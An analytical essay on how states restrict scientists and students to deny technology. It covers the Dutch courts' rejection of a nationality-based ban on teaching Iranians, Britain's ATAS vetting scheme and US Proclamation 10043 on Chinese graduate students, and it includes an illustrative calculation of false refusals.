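# Restrictions on scientists and researchers as a means of denying technology

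## The UN ban on teaching Iranians and the Dutch court case

Technology denial means trying to stop or slow another state or group in acquiring a technology. Governments usually do this by controlling equipment and materials, but they can also restrict the people who have the knowledge or want to learn it. They bar students from courses, refuse visas and stop specialists from leaving the country or changing employer, and in Iran attackers have killed nuclear scientists.

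Resolution 1737, which the UN Security Council adopted on 23 December 2006, imposed the first UN sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme. Most of its provisions concern equipment, materials and money, but paragraph 17 concerns teaching. The paragraph, reprinted in English in the Dutch Supreme Court's annual report for 2012 (*verslag over 2012*), calls on all states to "exercise vigilance and prevent specialized teaching or training of Iranian nationals" in disciplines that would contribute to Iran's sensitive nuclear work (enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water) or to systems for delivering nuclear weapons. It covers teaching on a state's own territory and teaching by its citizens abroad.

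The Council named a nationality but did not list disciplines, set a level of study or provide for exceptions. Its wording can be read in two ways. On the strict reading, states must keep Iranians out of the sensitive disciplines because of their nationality. On the looser reading, states must prevent teaching that would contribute to Iran's programme, and the Council used the words "Iranian nationals" only to indicate where it expected the danger to come from. The Dutch government adopted the strict reading, which three courts rejected.

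### The Dutch rules of 2008

Kernenergie in Nederland, a chronicle of nuclear energy in the Netherlands, reports that the government began by writing privately to all Dutch universities, colleges and research institutes in September 2007, urgently appealing to them to keep Iranians away from teaching about nuclear weapons. By the following January it had emerged that the universities of Twente and Eindhoven were no longer admitting any students or staff from Iran. This exclusion was much wider than the letter had asked for, probably because refusing all Iranians is the safest choice for a university that cannot tell which courses matter and fears being blamed for a wrong guess.

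The formal rule came out on 1 July 2008 as an amendment to the Dutch sanctions regulation on Iran, the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Wijziging Sanctieregeling Iran 2007* (2008). It banned anyone from giving Iranian nationals access to certain databases or to five nuclear sites (the plants of the enrichment company Urenco, the research reactor in Delft, the research reactors in Petten, the power station at Borssele and the radioactive-waste store COVRA). It also banned giving them specialised training that might help Iran's nuclear or missile work, unless the education minister granted an exemption. An annex gave a non-exhaustive list of nine fields, including rocket fuels, laser enrichment, vacuum technology, composite materials and metalworking on computer-controlled machine tools with three or more axes. The training ban did not cover bachelor's courses because the ministry thought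 them too general to be dangerous.

Because the Council had spoken of preventing teaching, the ministry applied the prohibition to those who teach. A university, company or private person who broke it committed an economic offence. The ban also applied to Dutch citizens who taught abroad.

This was class-based exclusion, in which the government refused people because they belonged to a group. The group included Iranians who also held a Dutch passport, and they could not leave it because Iranians cannot renounce their nationality, as Univers, the news site of Tilburg University, pointed out. In its explanatory note, the ministry accepted that Iran's government would not obviously benefit from what refugees and other dual nationals learned, and it offered the exemption procedure as the remedy. The ministry was conceding that nationality is a poor guide to the risk, yet it left the people it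 had wrongly caught to depend on a minister's permission. It provided no exemption for the five sites.

Dutch officials had a national reason to worry. From 1972 to 1975 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist with an engineering degree from Delft, worked at an Amsterdam laboratory. The laboratory did contract work for the Dutch partner in Urenco, a British-Dutch-German company that enriches uranium in gas centrifuges. Khan translated centrifuge documents as part of his job, left for Pakistan at the end of 1975, and used what he had copied and learned to build that country's enrichment programme. His network later sold the technology to customers including Iran. The first centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, derive from designs Khan took from the Netherlands. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court quashed the conviction two years later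 because the prosecution had not properly served the summons.

The foreign ministry did not mention Khan in its 2008 note, so his influence on the rule can only be inferred, though Urenco comes first on the list of closed sites. Khan was an employee who read confidential drawings at work. His case is a good argument for controlling who enters enrichment plants and what they may read there, but a weak one for keeping master's students out of a course on metal alloys. A list of suspect nationalities would also have caught him only if it had included Pakistan in 1972.

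### Three rulings against the state

A student, a doctoral candidate and a professor sued. All three worked in the exact sciences, lived in the Netherlands and held both Dutch and Iranian nationality. According to a press release from the claimants' side, berthub.eu's *Gerechtshof*, an action group of Iranian students went to court with them, and together they called the rule discriminatory, stigmatising, unnecessary and ineffective.

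Equal-treatment law allows the state to distinguish by nationality only if it gives an objective and reasonable justification. The government therefore had to justify both its aim of keeping nuclear knowledge from Iran and its use of nationality to pursue that aim. On 3 February 2010 the district court in The Hague held that the government had not justified its use of nationality and declared the rule non-binding, which in Dutch law means that the state cannot enforce it against the people who brought the case.

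The government appealed and rewrote the rule while the appeal was pending. It published the new version in the Staatscourant, the government gazette, as the *Regeling van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2010). The new version dropped the site ban because ministers now thought it too remote from the resolution's subject, the transfer of knowledge. The first part of the 2008 rule to be dropped was therefore the one closest to Khan's case. The minister would refuse an exemption only if the applicant posed an unacceptably large risk, and anyone refused could object and then appeal. The government said it wanted to make clear that it had nothing against Iranians as a group and was targeting certain individuals. This moved some way towards individual vetting, in which each case is decided on evidence about the person and the work. But the nine fields stayed the same and only Iranians needed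 an exemption, so a Pakistani student could still enrol in a course on laser enrichment without one.

The appeal court in The Hague upheld the first ruling on 26 April 2011. Univers reported that the education minister had told parliament the rule kept no Iranian student from a course in practice, but that the appeal judges found it had held back the three claimants' careers. The minister's defence is awkward even if true, because a ban that turned nobody away could have denied Iran much only by discouraging people from applying, which would also have kept students out.

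In July 2011, after the state had lost twice in court, the foreign minister, Uri Rosenthal, told parliament in the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2011) that the judgment protected only the claimants and that the state would keep applying the rule to other Iranians. He argued for a further appeal on the grounds that, in the state's view, the distinction by nationality followed directly from resolution 1737, and that the appeal court's statements about UN resolutions and other treaty duties mattered well beyond this case.

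The Supreme Court rejected that appeal on 14 December 2012, as its advocate general, who advises the court before it rules, had recommended. According to the court's summary, the judges asked how much freedom the state had in carrying out the resolution, and whether it had done everything in its power to reconcile the resolution with its duty not to discriminate. They found that paragraph 17 can be read as requiring no distinction by nationality. They observed that other countries had carried it out without making one, and the state's reasons why this was impossible in the Netherlands did not convince them.

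The court relied heavily on that comparison with other countries. If other governments implemented the same sentence without singling out Iranians, it can evidently be read that way. The comparison also showed that a milder method existed. Britain, for instance, had since 2007 vetted students from outside the European Economic Area by the subject they meant to study. Under the human-rights proportionality test, a restriction must have a legal basis and a legitimate aim, be the least intrusive means that works, and cost no more than it gains. A state that passes over a milder method must therefore explain why it would fail at home. The comparison cannot establish whether the foreign schemes kept knowledge from Iran, and nothing in the court's summary suggests that the judges looked into it. A government could fairly object that the comparison shows only that such schemes are feasible.

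The judges faulted the state for not trying hard enough to avoid a nationality test, but left it free to withhold dangerous knowledge from particular people, including Iranians. Univers overstated the ruling when it reported in its headline that universities could no longer refuse Iranian students.

Press accounts also disagree about which treaty the Netherlands had breached. Univers named the European Convention on Human Rights, while Kernenergie in Nederland, writing about the first ruling, named article 26 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the UN treaty that guarantees equality before the law. The Supreme Court's summary shows that the lower courts had relied on both, finding the rule contrary to article 26 of the Covenant and article 1 of the Twelfth Protocol to the European Convention. The Supreme Court let that finding stand. The Protocol is broader than the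 Convention's original ban on discrimination, article 14, which applies only to the enjoyment of other Convention rights, so a complaint must fall within the scope of one of them. The Protocol forbids discrimination in any right that the law grants, but it binds only the states that have ratified it. Iranians in a country that has not ratified it would have to rest their case on the Covenant or on national law.

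### A Security Council duty against a human-rights duty

The state's best argument came from article 103 of the UN Charter, which gives members' obligations under the Charter priority over conflicting obligations under any other treaty. The Charter also obliges members to carry out the Security Council's decisions. If paragraph 17 requires states to treat Iranians differently, that requirement would therefore override the Covenant and the Twelfth Protocol, and the claimants would lose no matter how poor an indicator of risk nationality is.

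This reasoning can be challenged at several points. One is whether paragraph 17 creates "obligations". The Council wrote "calls upon" there, but elsewhere in the same resolution it "decides" that states shall do something, and lawyers disagree about whether the softer phrase creates a duty. It can, because the International Court of Justice held in 1971 that states had to comply with a Council resolution on Namibia that used it. Rosenthal told parliament that the resolution on Iran obliged member states to act. A court can also read the resolution so that a state can satisfy both duties at once, which leaves no conflict. Or it can hold that article 103 ranks treaties between states and has no bearing on a judge's power to test a domestic regulation against fundamental rights.

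The Supreme Court could draw on two recent European judgments. *Kadi* (2008) concerned a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen because the Security Council had put him on a terrorism list. The EU's Court of Justice held that it must in principle fully review whether EU measures respect fundamental rights, even when those measures carry out a Security Council resolution. The European Court of Human Rights decided *Nada v. Switzerland* in September 2012, three months before the Dutch ruling. Switzerland had applied a UN travel ban to an elderly man living in a tiny Italian enclave inside its territory, so that for years he could hardly leave it. The court found that Switzerland had some limited latitude in applying the resolutions and had not shown that it tried to harmonise its duties as far as possible, so it said it did not need to decide which duty ranked higher. The two questions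 the Dutch judges asked closely resemble those in *Nada*.

*The Thin Line Between Deference and Indifference* (Busstra, 2014) argued that the Supreme Court followed the two European courts too easily and developed no independent reasoning, at a time when the influence of international courts was already contentious in Dutch politics. Busstra considered the Supreme Court's view rather dualist. A dualist legal system keeps international and domestic law separate, so a judge can test a domestic measure against fundamental rights without first settling what the UN Charter requires. The Dutch tradition is monist, which means that judges apply treaties directly, including article 103 of the Charter. A court in that tradition would be expected to address article 103 and explain how it affects the Covenant.

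Busstra was a senior policy adviser at the foreign ministry, whose regulation the court had just struck down, but her main complaint is about the court's reasoning, and there she seems to have a point. The flaw probably did not affect the outcome, because a strictly monist court could have reached the same result through the judges' first answer. If paragraph 17 can be read without a nationality test, the two duties do not conflict and article 103 does not apply. But if the Council had written that it "decides" that all states shall exclude Iranian nationals from a list of named courses, states would have had no latitude and a court could not have harmonised the two duties. The Dutch judgment gives little guidance on what a court should do in that case.

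### The exemption scheme and the return of the ban

The government took most of a year to change the rule. In February 2013 the newspaper *Trouw* reported that the Netherlands was still excluding Iranians from certain courses despite the judgment. Two members of parliament asked the education minister, Jet Bussemaker, about the report. She objected that the article had left out what the cabinet was already doing (van Dijk, Van Meenen and Bussemaker, 2013, *Vragen van de leden Jasper van Dijk (SP) en Van Meenen (D66)*).

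The replacement regulation, set out in the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2013), took effect in November 2013. It removed the discrimination by requiring an exemption for anyone who wanted to acquire the listed knowledge above bachelor's level. Timmermans (2013), in *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, told parliament that this meant all researchers, doctoral candidates and master's students, whatever their nationality or country of origin. The education minister had to grant the exemption unless he thought the risk that the knowledge would reach Iran's programme was unacceptably large.

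At the same time the list of fields shrank from nine broad areas to six entries, all at the Technical University of Delft: reactor physics, the layout and working of the reactor hall, hypersonic aerodynamics, guidance and navigation systems, re-entry technology, and a student rocket project called Stratos. The government said it wanted to cover only the most advanced knowledge. The later history gives little support to the idea that a ministry draws its lists more carefully once Dutch students also have to fill in the forms.

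In 2015 Iran and six powers concluded the nuclear deal, and the EU suspended its version of the teaching ban. Screening resumed in 2019, this time over missiles. EU sanctions still prohibited technical assistance to Iran's ballistic missile programme, and the European Commission gave the opinion that some higher education and applied research can count as such assistance. A desk at the education ministry began checking people bound for sensitive fields and passed doubtful cases to a task force of officials from the education and foreign ministries. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken van 2 juni 2023* (2023) gave this work a firmer legal basis. The officials only advised, and the university remained responsible for complying with the sanctions.

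The officials checked professors, postdocs, doctoral candidates, technical support staff and master's students at the research stage. They exempted students who were still taking courses, on the ground that course material is available in open sources. The control therefore focused on tacit knowledge, the skill people gain by practice and by working with others, which documents do not fully convey. The officials monitored student projects for the same reason. This rule was better targeted than the 2008 one.

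On 28 August 2025, France, Germany and Britain triggered snapback, the procedure in the nuclear deal for restoring the lifted UN sanctions. The Security Council had thirty days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, and did not. Nichols (2025), in *UN Arms Embargo, Other Sanctions Reimposed on Iran Over Nuclear Programme*, reported that the UN reinstated the sanctions at midnight GMT on 28 September, and that Russia called them illegitimate. China and Iran also reject the step, arguing among other things that the three European governments had broken the deal themselves and so could not invoke snapback. A government that thinks snapback is void will also think that paragraph 17 no longer applies, so an applicant whom Delft turns down can try a university in that country.

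EU governments treat snapback as valid. On 29 September 2025 they removed the clause that had suspended the teaching ban, so article 21 of the EU's 2010 decision on Iran applied again and every member state had to implement it. The Dutch did so in the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken van 26 februari 2026* (2026), which took effect on 6 March, more than five months after the UN sanctions returned. The regulation turned what had been advice back into a prohibition. Universities may not offer the listed knowledge above bachelor's level to anyone, of any nationality, without an exemption from the education minister. The foreign ministry cited the 2012 judgment as the reason for leaving nationality out. The ban applies only to new cases, and people whom officials had already assessed under the missile screening need no exemption.

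The list of fields is long this time, with fourteen entries, many of them whole disciplines such as advanced physics, advanced materials science, advanced electrical engineering, and aviation and space technology. It also includes advanced computer simulation and related computer science. The ban again covers master's students who are only taking courses, although officials had reasoned in 2019 that what they learn is in open sources. A Dutch graduate starting a master's in mechanical engineering may now need a minister's permission because of sanctions on Iran.

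It is less clear how neutral the scheme is in practice. Officials look for a personal, academic or professional network in Iran, and the ministry acknowledged that an applicant's name and birthplace together can reveal ethnicity. It asks applicants to cover their passport photograph, but a test of ties to Iran will still fall mostly on people with Iranian families. The test is easier to justify than the old rule, because a tie to a weapons laboratory is better evidence about a person than a passport is. But a cousin in Isfahan is also weak evidence, so the justification depends largely on which ties lead to a refusal. The ministry published no refusal figures with the new rule, so its effect on admissions is unknown beyond the extra step it adds for everyone.

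In June 2026 European governments were reportedly ready to lift sanctions on Iran. The Dutch exemption requirement is based on article 21, so applicants will remain subject to it until the EU governments suspend or repeal that article, as they did in 2015, and the Dutch amend their own regulation to match. Even then, the missile screening that preceded snapback could continue, because it is based on other articles and began in 2019, while the teaching ban was suspended.

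## Security vetting of foreign students and researchers in Britain

Since 30 November 2007, Britain has checked people individually through the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS). People from most countries need a government certificate before they start postgraduate study or research in a sensitive subject. The scheme bars no nationality outright, and an Iranian who wants to do a doctorate in physics fills in the same form as an Indian or a Brazilian.

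The scheme was first aimed at weapons of mass destruction, the concern stated in the now withdrawn guidance *The Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)* (2011). The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) added advanced conventional military technology some time after September 2020, according to the update log of a privacy notice (FCDO, 2020). This greatly widened the scheme, because far more research can contribute to a drone or a radar than to a nuclear warhead. From 21 May 2021 the government also vetted employed researchers. Heriot-Watt University's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*, a guidance note for staff, explains that this included people already working in Britain whose visas came up for renewal. A chemist could therefore need clearance to keep a job that had not required it when she took it.

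### Who needs a certificate

The Home Office's *Immigration Rules Appendix ATAS* exempts the nationals of 38 countries: the 27 members of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, Switzerland, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Other foreigners need a certificate if their subject is on the list, unless they have permanent residence or fall under another exception. Under the FCDO's current guidance, *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*, a dual national is exempt if they use a valid passport from an exempt country for the visa. Under the Dutch rule of 2008, by contrast, a Dutch passport did not exempt an Iranian.

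The list of subjects that require a certificate for research and research degrees covers most of science and engineering, including zoology, plant sciences and astronomy. Artificial intelligence, computer science, software engineering and mathematics each have their own entry. The list for taught master's degrees has only seven subjects, including physics, materials science and aerospace engineering, and none in computing. A Chinese graduate can therefore take a taught master's in AI without a certificate but needs one for a doctorate in it. Dutch officials made a similar distinction in 2019.

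A project can fall under several subjects at once, such as medical research that involves AI. In such cases, the university must identify every relevant subject code and apply for clearance if any of them requires it, according to the University of Oxford's staff page *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*.

Two exceptions are hard to reconcile with the aim of controlling tacit knowledge. Employed researchers need an ATAS certificate for their work visa only if the employer is licensed to sponsor students, so a company without that licence can hire the same person for the same work without an ATAS check. Researchers on a Global Talent visa, which Britain offers to leading and promising people in their fields, do not need a certificate for their employment. Export-control law applies in both cases, but it mostly regulates what leaves the country and does not provide for vetting the people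 an employer hires.

### What applicants submit and how officials decide

The application is free and online. Applicants list their previous studies, jobs, publications and funding, and explain any gaps in employment. They name two referees, one from their home country and one academic. Students on taught courses list their modules, while researchers describe their project. Both add a personal statement. A student whose supervisor or course content changes has to apply again.

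Officials check all this against academic and official records. The FCDO warns that it will treat information it cannot confirm as false, and that false information leads to refusal. This is a reasonable defence against forged degrees but harsh on an honest applicant whose university has lost its records in a war.

The government's Counter-Proliferation and Arms Control Centre issues the certificates. Under the Immigration Rules, the scheme is meant to prevent transfers of knowledge that "could develop, advance or support" a weapons programme. Neither the rules nor the FCDO's guidance states how likely such a transfer must be before officials refuse someone, or whether they must suspect the applicant of bad intentions. Almost any advanced engineering could support a weapons programme, so decisions must depend on how officials weigh the risk, which the public cannot see.

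The ATAS team e-mails its decision to the applicant and informs the university. The guidance does not commit the team to giving reasons. A refused applicant can ask for an appeal by writing to the team at its general enquiries address. The guidance mentions no independent tribunal. An applicant can in principle seek judicial review, but it is difficult to contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it.

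A refused applicant must wait 90 days before reapplying for the same course at the same institution, but can apply immediately for a different course or to a different university. This is good evidence that officials assess individual cases, because they refuse a particular person for a particular piece of work.

### Applications, refusals and delays

Seema Malhotra, a foreign office minister, told MPs in January 2026 that applications to the Academic Technology Approval Scheme had risen from about 17,000 in 2017 to about 35,000 in 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's copy of the Commons record, *Tuesday 13th January 2026* (2026). On the same day, Times Higher Education's *‘Serious failings’ in UK security checks on researchers* (2026) quoted her ministry as saying there were nearly 40,000 a year, with about 3 per cent rejected in 2024. The higher figure may be more accurate, since there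 had already been 33,945 applications by 13 November, according to a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2025).

The UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in July 2026, shows that officials approved 28,370 applications in 2025 and refused 1,343, or 4.5 per cent of decisions. They refused 4 per cent of students (997) and 7.3 per cent of researchers (346). The higher rate for researchers is consistent with a scheme aimed at tacit knowledge, though the report does not explain it. The overall refusal rate rose from 3 per cent in 2024, but part of the rise may be due to a change in method, because the ministry may have calculated the 2024 rate from all applications, including withdrawn ones. Full-year figures for 2026 are due in the next annual report.

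The government publishes no breakdown by nationality. In 2011 the Information Commissioner, who rules on freedom-of-information disputes, accepted that national security justified withholding a breakdown of refused applications. The summary in the ICO's *Foreign and Commonwealth Office* (2011) records that a tribunal dismissed the appeal. Times Higher Education's *Overseas researchers in limbo over UK security clearance delays* (2022) reported that most of the people vetted came from China and India.

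Vetting delays people whom officials eventually clear. The ministry aims to decide within 30 working days and says it does so in 98 per cent of cases, which is consistent with the 670 late applications in the written answer. But 30 working days is six weeks, the visa application often comes afterwards, and demand peaks before the autumn term. The Russell Group, an association of research universities, said in *ATAS vetting scheme delays deterring talent and putting research projects at risk* (2023) that researchers had pulled out of projects and businesses had withdrawn investment. Wendy Chamberlain, the MP who called the January 2026 debate, said that a tenth of ATAS students at the University of St Andrews had their start dates affected in the previous year.

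She also described a Syrian academic at St Andrews who was renewing his visa when his father died. He missed the funeral while waiting for the Home Office to tell him whether he could travel, and then learned that leaving would mean restarting both his visa and ATAS applications. When Chamberlain rang the foreign ministry's helpline, the person who answered did not know what ATAS was. Malhotra replied that the ATAS team expedited the case once it heard of it and finished in about 14 days. The published guidance rules out any fast track, but applicants can evidently get one if their MP presses their case.

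### How far the scheme avoids class-based exclusion

The government responds to the charge of discrimination by saying that the scheme is "country-agnostic", the term it used in a parliamentary answer of October 2023 (UK Parliament, 2023). This is wrong as a description of who must apply, which depends on nationality. A French engineer who has spent ten years at a Chinese military university needs no certificate, while an engineer from Turkey, a NATO ally, needs one even if she has never worked outside Ankara.

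It may be right about how officials treat the people they do check. A refusal rate of 4.5 per cent rules out a general ban on the nationalities that make up most of the applicants. In this respect ATAS is much milder than Proclamation 10043, the American order that bars some Chinese graduate students and researchers because of their institutional ties. But the overall rate cannot rule out a ban on a small group. If 300 people from one country had applied in 2025 and officials had refused them all, they would account for fewer than a quarter of the 1,343 refusals, and nobody outside the government could tell.

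Figures by nationality would help to settle this, but the government has given two reasons for withholding them. In the 2023 answer it said that the scheme is country-agnostic, and in another answer, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, it cited national security. The security reason is stronger, since a hostile government could use refusal rates to judge which of its applicants were getting through. The claim that the scheme treats countries alike is a reason to publish the figures, because they would test it. An independent reviewer with access to the files could check the claim without publishing anything useful to a foreign intelligence service.

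Malhotra defended the scheme as a whole by saying that sensitive knowledge cannot be recovered once shared, and that Britain can stay open to foreign talent only if it also protects its research. She said work was under way to sort applications faster, add staff for complex cases and improve IT. These points do not address the exemption list. A defender of the list could say that officials have limited time and should spend it where the risk is higher, and that the exempt countries are mostly allies with controls of their own. This is a fair argument for checking some people more closely than others, but a weaker one for not checking a French or American applicant at all. The EU exemption also has a historical cause, because EU citizens had a legal right to move to Britain in 2007. Since Brexit, the exemption has been a choice.

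A legal challenge like the Dutch one would be harder in Britain. The Dutch claimants were suing their own government, whereas ATAS applies only to people under immigration control, whom states routinely treat differently according to nationality. Britain has also not ratified the Twelfth Protocol, on which the Dutch courts relied.

The Dutch government has been planning a broader screening law, which would cover sensitive knowledge in general, not only knowledge that might help Iran. The education ministry put a draft out for public consultation in 2025. The Iran regulation of February 2026 is a separate measure. Dutch policy on research security is officially country-neutral, and after the Supreme Court's ruling of 2012 a British-style list of exempt nationalities would need careful justification. Screening everyone avoids that difficulty, but it means checking many more people who pose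 no risk, some of whom will fail.

### A worked example of false refusals

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 10,000 people apply and 10 of them intend to pass on secrets. Vetting catches 9 of the 10 but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 9,990, or about 500 people. If officials refuse everyone flagged, they refuse about 509 people, of whom only 9, or 1.8 per cent, intended to pass on secrets.

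Innocent applicants outnumber guilty ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among the innocent produces far more refusals than refusing every guilty applicant would. This surprises people because a check that catches nine out of ten guilty applicants sounds accurate. The table shows the results under different assumptions, always for 10,000 applicants.

| Intend to pass on secrets | Share of these caught | Share of the rest wrongly flagged | Rightly refused | Wrongly refused | Refusals that are correct |
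|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 5% | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 100% | 5% | 10 | about 500 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 90% | 1% | 9 | about 100 | 8.3% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.1% | 9 | about 10 | 47% |
| 100 | 90% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1 | 90% | 5% | about 1 | about 500 | 0.2% |

Catching ten culprits out of ten instead of nine hardly raises the share of refusals that are correct. Reducing false alarms raises it a great deal, and so does vetting a group in which a larger proportion of people are dangerous. The best statistical argument for the exemption list is that it limits vetting to such a group, provided that the exempt nationalities carry less risk.

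Nobody outside the government knows the true values for ATAS, but the 2025 totals allow a rough check. If even half of the 1,343 refusals were correct in the sense of the example, about 670 applicants, or one in 44, were planning to pass on secrets, which seems high.

The government could reply that refusals should not be judged by the applicant's intentions. An honest missile engineer who returns to his employer after a doctorate in Britain may transfer knowledge without breaking any promise, and officials may be right to refuse him. By that standard, many more refusals could be correct. The government could also argue that one person like Khan does more damage than the loss of 500 university places. That may be true, but it assumes that vetting would have stopped him. Khan seems to have offered his services to Pakistan only in 1974, two years after the Amsterdam laboratory hired him, so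 a check in 1972 might have found nothing.

A second check would correct many of the errors. If a separate reviewer cleared 90 per cent of the innocent people in the first row and upheld the refusals of 90 per cent of the guilty, about 50 innocent people would remain refused instead of 500, but roughly one more culprit would get through. The gain depends on the reviewer having new information, such as the applicant's answer to the suspicion against him. An applicant who appeals to the ATAS team without knowing its reasons has to guess what to answer.

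## United States visa bars on Chinese students and researchers

Since June 2020 the United States has refused visas to some Chinese graduate students and researchers because of where they have studied or worked. *Proclamation 10043* (Trump, 2020) suspended the entry of Chinese nationals with ties to any organisation in China that "implements or supports" its "military-civil fusion strategy". The tie can be a present or past job, course of study or research project, or current funding. The order covers people who come to study or do research on F (student) visas or J (exchange visitor) visas, which many visiting researchers use.

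Military-civil fusion is Beijing's policy of making civilian and military research serve each other. Trump defined it as action by or for the Chinese state to acquire foreign technology and divert it to the armed forces, but other parts of the US government define it differently. *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students* (Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk, 2021), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, quotes a State Department document on the policy. According to that document, fusion aims to put any technology available to anyone under Chinese jurisdiction at the regime's disposal. Under that description, almost any Chinese university could count as supporting it.

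Trump exempted undergraduates, permanent residents, the spouses of citizens and permanent residents, people in fields that would not contribute to military-civil fusion, and anyone whose entry officials consider to be in the national interest. The order also appears not to cover researchers whom American universities hire on H-1B visas, the usual visa for skilled workers. Britain left a similar gap for holders of its Global Talent visa.

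### How consular officers apply it

The secretary of state decides, in his "sole discretion", whom the order covers. The government published the order without lists of institutions or fields. Secrecy makes the rule harder for Beijing to evade, but it also prevents students from finding out in advance whether their degrees disqualify them.

*Students hit out at US visa refusals* (Zhu, 2021), an article in the state-owned China Daily, reports that one applicant's refusal sheet gave the reason as "attendance at Harbin Institute of Technology". It also describes a student who lost his visa because he had gone to a high school affiliated to Northwestern Polytechnical University, and another who had listed a short exchange at Harbin in his application. China Daily had an interest in finding absurd cases, and the students' accounts are hard to check. But the order sets no minimum length of stay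 and does not require the applicant to have done military work, so the cases are at least compatible with its text.

Harbin and Northwestern Polytechnical belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defence", civilian universities with long-standing ties to the arms industry. Zwetsloot and colleagues assumed that the order mainly targets these seven and four other universities on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply.

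The exemption for harmless fields probably helps few scientists. CSET researchers compared Chinese lists of military-civil fusion technologies with academic disciplines and concluded that every major field of science, technology, engineering and mathematics could be relevant, including the life sciences. If officials take the same view, a Harbin graduate who wants to study crop genetics would be no more exempt than one who wants to study missile guidance. The rule excludes graduates as a class, and they cannot leave that class any more than an Iranian could give up his nationality under the Dutch rule. Many of them chose their university at about eighteen, and strong students have ordinary reasons to choose the Seven Sons, which are among China's elite universities.

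The order lasts until a president ends it. Immigration lawyers at Law and Border say Joe Biden's administration kept enforcing it. Trump does not appear to have withdrawn it in his second term.

### The older case-by-case check

American consulates could already vet such applicants individually. Under Visas Mantis, a procedure dating from the 1990s, a consular officer who sees a sensitive field on an application asks Washington for a security opinion before deciding. The officer can then refuse the visa on a statutory ground that covers espionage, sabotage and illegal technology transfer. The State Department's *Immigrant and Nonimmigrant Visa Ineligibilities* records 136 findings on this ground against applicants for temporary visas in the 2024 fiscal year, across all nationalities.

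The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, argued in 2020 that this check and the export-control laws might make the new order redundant. The State Department disagreed, and one of its officials had told the Senate in 2018 that the department lacked adequate powers to refuse Chinese students it considered a risk.

The older ground for refusing a visa left a gap because it depends on an intention to do something unlawful. A student who learns materials science in an open laboratory and then joins a missile maker at home may break no American law. Export controls do not cover most of what the student would learn, because they exempt fundamental research, which is work intended for open publication. But a rule about applicants' old universities addresses only indirectly what they will do with their knowledge. In 2012 Congress took a more direct approach to Iranians, barring those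 who come to study for a career in Iran's energy sector or nuclear programme. That rule also applies to one nationality, but it makes the applicant's plans part of the test. Officers used it 80 times in 2024.

### How many people the order stops

The State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas under the order by 8 September 2020, a spokeswoman said in a statement printed by The Express Tribune. In the 2021 fiscal year, consular officers refused 1,964 applications under the order, and 47 applicants overcame the refusal, according to The PIE News, which covers international education. Consulates resumed processing student visas only in May 2021, after the pandemic closures, so most of those refusals probably came in about the last five months of the fiscal year.

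Later figures are less precise. The State Department recorded 1,209 refusals of temporary visas in 2023 and 1,102 in 2024 under section 212(f) of the immigration act, which lets the president suspend the entry of any class of foreigners. These totals cover every proclamation under that section, including some unrelated to China, so there were at most 1,102 formal refusals under Proclamation 10043 in 2024, and probably fewer. The totals leave out applicants whose cases are stuck in "administrative processing", because officers record those under another heading.

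Zwetsloot and colleagues used a different method to estimate the number affected. They collected the 11 universities' published reports on where their graduates went in 2019. Where a report gave only the total going abroad, they assumed that 32 per cent had gone to the United States, the average for the universities that did give a breakdown. This gave an estimate of 2,847 people who went straight from one of the 11 to an American university. The researchers treated that as a minimum, since it leaves out people who had worked or studied elsewhere in between and people whom officers might exclude because of an employer or a scholarship. Their final estimate was 3,000 to 5,000 students a year, which they gave with low confidence.

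The estimate is equal to between 16 and 27 per cent of the roughly 18,700 Chinese students who started a STEM graduate programme in 2019. Officials preferred to compare such numbers with all 370,000 Chinese students in the United States, which makes the share about 1 per cent. But most of those students were not applying for a visa that year, and many were undergraduates, whom the order exempts.

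The estimate is well above the official refusal counts, partly because it includes people who expect a refusal and so never apply. The difference cannot be used as a count of those people, because officers may have applied the order more narrowly than was assumed in the estimate, and fewer Chinese graduates may have wanted to come after 2020 for other reasons.

About three-quarters of the affected students were probably going to study for master's degrees. Barring them is poorly suited to controlling tacit knowledge, and both the Dutch screening of 2019 and the British scheme are less strict with taught courses. The CSET team cited China specialists and university officials who argue that researchers pose a higher risk of technology transfer, on average, than students do. But the team had too little data on researchers to estimate how many the order would stop.

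### The revocations announced in May 2025

On 28 May 2025 Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with connections to the Communist Party or in "critical fields". He also promised closer scrutiny of future applicants from China and Hong Kong. Rubio did not say which fields were critical. The party has about 100 million members.

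The Niskanen Center's *How will revoking Chinese student visas actually work* contrasts revoking visas by field with the 2020 order, which is based on ties to listed universities. Revocation by field would affect a Tsinghua graduate working on semiconductors who has no tie to a listed university, but not a Harbin graduate in a harmless subject. If the government limited revocation to work with clear defence applications, it would mostly affect graduate students in particular programmes at large research universities. If the government included all 18 technologies on its official list of critical technologies, revocation could cover nearly all of STEM.

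Little of this seems to have happened. Two weeks after the announcement, Trump said that Chinese students would remain welcome as part of a trade understanding with Beijing, and in August he spoke of admitting 600,000 of them. That month the State Department said it had revoked more than 6,000 student visas during the year, but that figure covered all nationalities, and the department mostly cited overstays and breaches of the law. It does not seem to have published a count of Chinese students who lost visas because of their field or party ties.

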